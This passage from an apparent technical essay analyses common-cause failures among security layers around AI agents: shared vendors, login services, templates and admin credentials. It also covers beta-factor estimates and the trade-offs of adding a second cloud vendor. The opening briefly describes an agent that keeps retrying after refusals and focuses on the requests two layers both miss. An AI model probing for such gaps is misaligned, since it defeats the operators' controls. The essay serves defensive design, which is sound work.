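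Some evidence suggests that different kinds of layers work well together around agents. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI models checking agents' actions missed the same dangerous ones almost five times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. A set of fixed rules and an AI model missed the same actions about as often as predicted.

The calculation assumes a fixed mix of requests, which no longer holds when an agent keeps trying after a refusal. If the agent learns that its own role is useless and uses only tokens it has found, A and B together miss 3.6% of its requests, twice their average. A and C still miss 0.19%, because they share no weak spot. OpenAI's agents could concentrate their efforts in this way by reading one another's notes. An operator facing an agent that keeps trying should judge a pair of layers by the kind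 of request the pair handles worst.

### What the layers around an agent share

The NRC looks for common causes of failure by grouping components with similar traits, such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. An operator can similarly check who supplies and configures each security layer, where it runs and who can change it.

Layers that look different often come from the same vendor. The booking company's agent has a narrow role, a separate cloud account and a set of organisation-wide denials, but one vendor enforces all three. If the vendor misidentifies the caller, as Microsoft's old tenant service did, all three may fail together.

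Products from different companies can also share an identity service. Andrew points out that Entra ID controls access to Microsoft 365, other companies' online software and systems on customers' premises. An operator could buy its code hosting, storage and broker from three vendors and still depend on one login service for all of them.

A single engineer or template can repeat a mistake in every layer. Andrew found that the three most common Azure faults all concerned storage accounts and that each affected 61% to 67% of Azure accounts. Andrew takes the similar percentages as a sign that several controls tend to be missing at once. That is plausible, but the percentages are compatible with anywhere from zero to 61% of accounts having all three faults. If the faults were independent, about 27% would have all three. An operator can find out whether faults occur together in its own accounts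 by counting how many have each combination.

A supplier that serves many customers can cause failures at all of them, as Irregular did for several AI companies and Salesloft did for users of Drift. For a single operator, the less obvious danger is that its suppliers may all depend on another company. For example, two security products from different companies may run in the same cloud region, and an outage there could stop both.

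Administrator credentials can entirely undo the separation between layers. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers of the internet's address system. Guessing a separate strong password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times the effort of guessing one, but the extra servers add almost nothing if all 13 share a hidden way in. An administrator credential that can rewrite the agent's role, open the firewall, stop the broker and delete the backup has the same effect. Improving each of those layers would not reduce this risk. The booking company would have to divide the credential's powers between separate identities.

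### The case for and against a second vendor

Companies that depend on one vendor usually respond by adding another. Whether this reduces risk depends on whether the agent must get past both vendors' controls to cause harm, or just one. Suppose each control has an independent 10% chance of failing. If the agent must get past both, the risk is 1%. If each vendor holds some of the company's sensitive data and the agent can reach both, either failure is enough and the risk is 19%. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud security report finds gaps differ by provider*, reports that more than two-thirds of organisations use several clouds, but the figure does not show how many use one cloud to protect against failures in another.

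A backup with another vendor reduces the risk of losing the data, because the agent would have to delete both copies, but it increases the risk of a leak, because either copy could leak. Encrypting the backup before it leaves the company, and keeping the key away from the backup vendor, removes most of that extra risk.

A second vendor also separates only some of the common causes:

| Common cause | Effect of adding a second vendor |
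|---|---|
| Flaw or outage in one vendor's access control | Separated, unless the second vendor depends on the first |
| One login service | Still shared if both vendors accept logins from it |
| One engineer, template or AI model writing the settings | Still shared unless someone else configures the second vendor |
| One administrator credential | Separated only if no identity can change both |
| Wrong idea of what the agent needs | Still shared |
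| Agent searching for a way through | Still shared, and the agent may have more places to search |

The strongest argument against a second vendor is that people have to configure it. Andrew found that the most common faults on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud barely overlap, so experience with one may not prepare a team for the common mistakes on another, though weak IAM controls affected 87% to 97% of accounts on all three. Lagonsin says similar risks have different names, settings and remedies on each platform. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Complexity Outpaces Security Defenses as Multi-Cloud Becomes the Norm* (2026), which covers a report by the security company Fortinet, says each new platform also brings another console, more integration work and more alerts.

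None of this shows that organisations with several clouds make more mistakes per account than those with one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 515 IT and security professionals in May. According to CIO Dive (2026), 92% said it was hard to get a full view of security policies across their cloud environments, and about two-thirds said a misconfigured security policy had caused an outage of a critical application in the past year. But the published results do not compare users of one cloud with users of several. Also, the outages presumably came from policies that blocked legitimate work, which is a different fault from giving an agent too much access. AlgoSec, a security company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

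A fair comparison would measure faults per account in single-cloud and multi-cloud organisations of similar size. Intruder's data might allow this comparison, but Andrew's published summary does not include it.

Without that evidence, an operator can still use the beta-factor model to estimate how many extra mistakes would cancel the benefit of using a second vendor. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, two layers at one vendor have a joint risk of 0.026. Suppose moving one layer to another vendor halves β to 0.1, but the added complexity makes both layers less reliable. The benefit disappears once each layer's failure rate rises from 10% to about 13%. A team that barely knows the new platform could easily make that many more mistakes.

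CIO Influence reports that 64% of security leaders in the Fortinet survey would choose a single-vendor security platform if they were starting afresh, while 27% would keep separate specialist tools. One platform may well reduce mistakes, but it also gives the layers more in common. If consolidation doubled β from 0.2 to 0.4, each layer's failure rate would have to fall from 10% to about 6% to keep the joint risk the same.

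A second vendor is therefore easiest to justify when the job is simple and the two systems are actually separate, as with a backup like the booking company's. Duplicating a whole system of roles and policies in another cloud is much harder to justify, especially if the same engineer would copy the same rules into it. The money will often be better spent on an egress filter or a broker that works differently from the vendor's access control.

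### Estimating β from an operator's own records

An operator could replace the invented value of β with an estimate based on its own failures. Breaches alone would be too few, and they are a misleading sample. Where several layers protect the same thing, harm happens only when all of them fail, so incidents would involve several failures even if those failures were independent. Virtualization Review's statement that cloud incidents rarely involve a single failed control therefore doesn't show that controls tend to fail together. The operator also needs to count the times one layer failed and another prevented the harm.

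Most of those cases will come from refusal tests and reviews of settings. For each failure, the operator records which layers would have let the forbidden action through, and why. Two layers count as a common failure only if one cause defeated both. Two unrelated mistakes that happen to exist in the same week are separate failures. With two layers, *C* common failures and *I* failures of one layer alone, the estimate is

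β ≈ 2*C* / (2*C* + *I*)

Each common failure counts twice because both layers fail. Suppose the booking company's records for its cloud policy and egress filter show 24 failures of one layer alone and 3 common failures, all from a shared template. The estimate is 6/(24 + 6), or 0.2.

Three common failures are too few to estimate β precisely. If the 27 events are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.05 to 0.45. With *p* = 0.1, the risk that both layers fail could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.8%. Even if the company had found 20 single-layer failures and no common ones, β could still be as high as about 0.24.

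The records will be few and biased. People may not write down a failure that did no harm because another layer worked, and leaving those failures out makes β look too high. A vendor flaw that left no logs makes β look too low. Once the company fixes the shared template, past failures become a poorer guide to future ones.

When the acceptable risk is very small, more testing cannot remove the uncertainty about whether layers will fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. They also found other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

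A rough estimate of β can still show whether a decision depends on it. A third layer would cut the joint risk by 58% if β is at the low end of the booking company's range, but by only 6% if it is at the high end. The company can't tell from 27 failures which end is closer to the truth, but a shared template caused all three common failures. Having someone else write and review the egress rules would probably cost less than a third layer, and would address a cause that has already made both existing layers fail.
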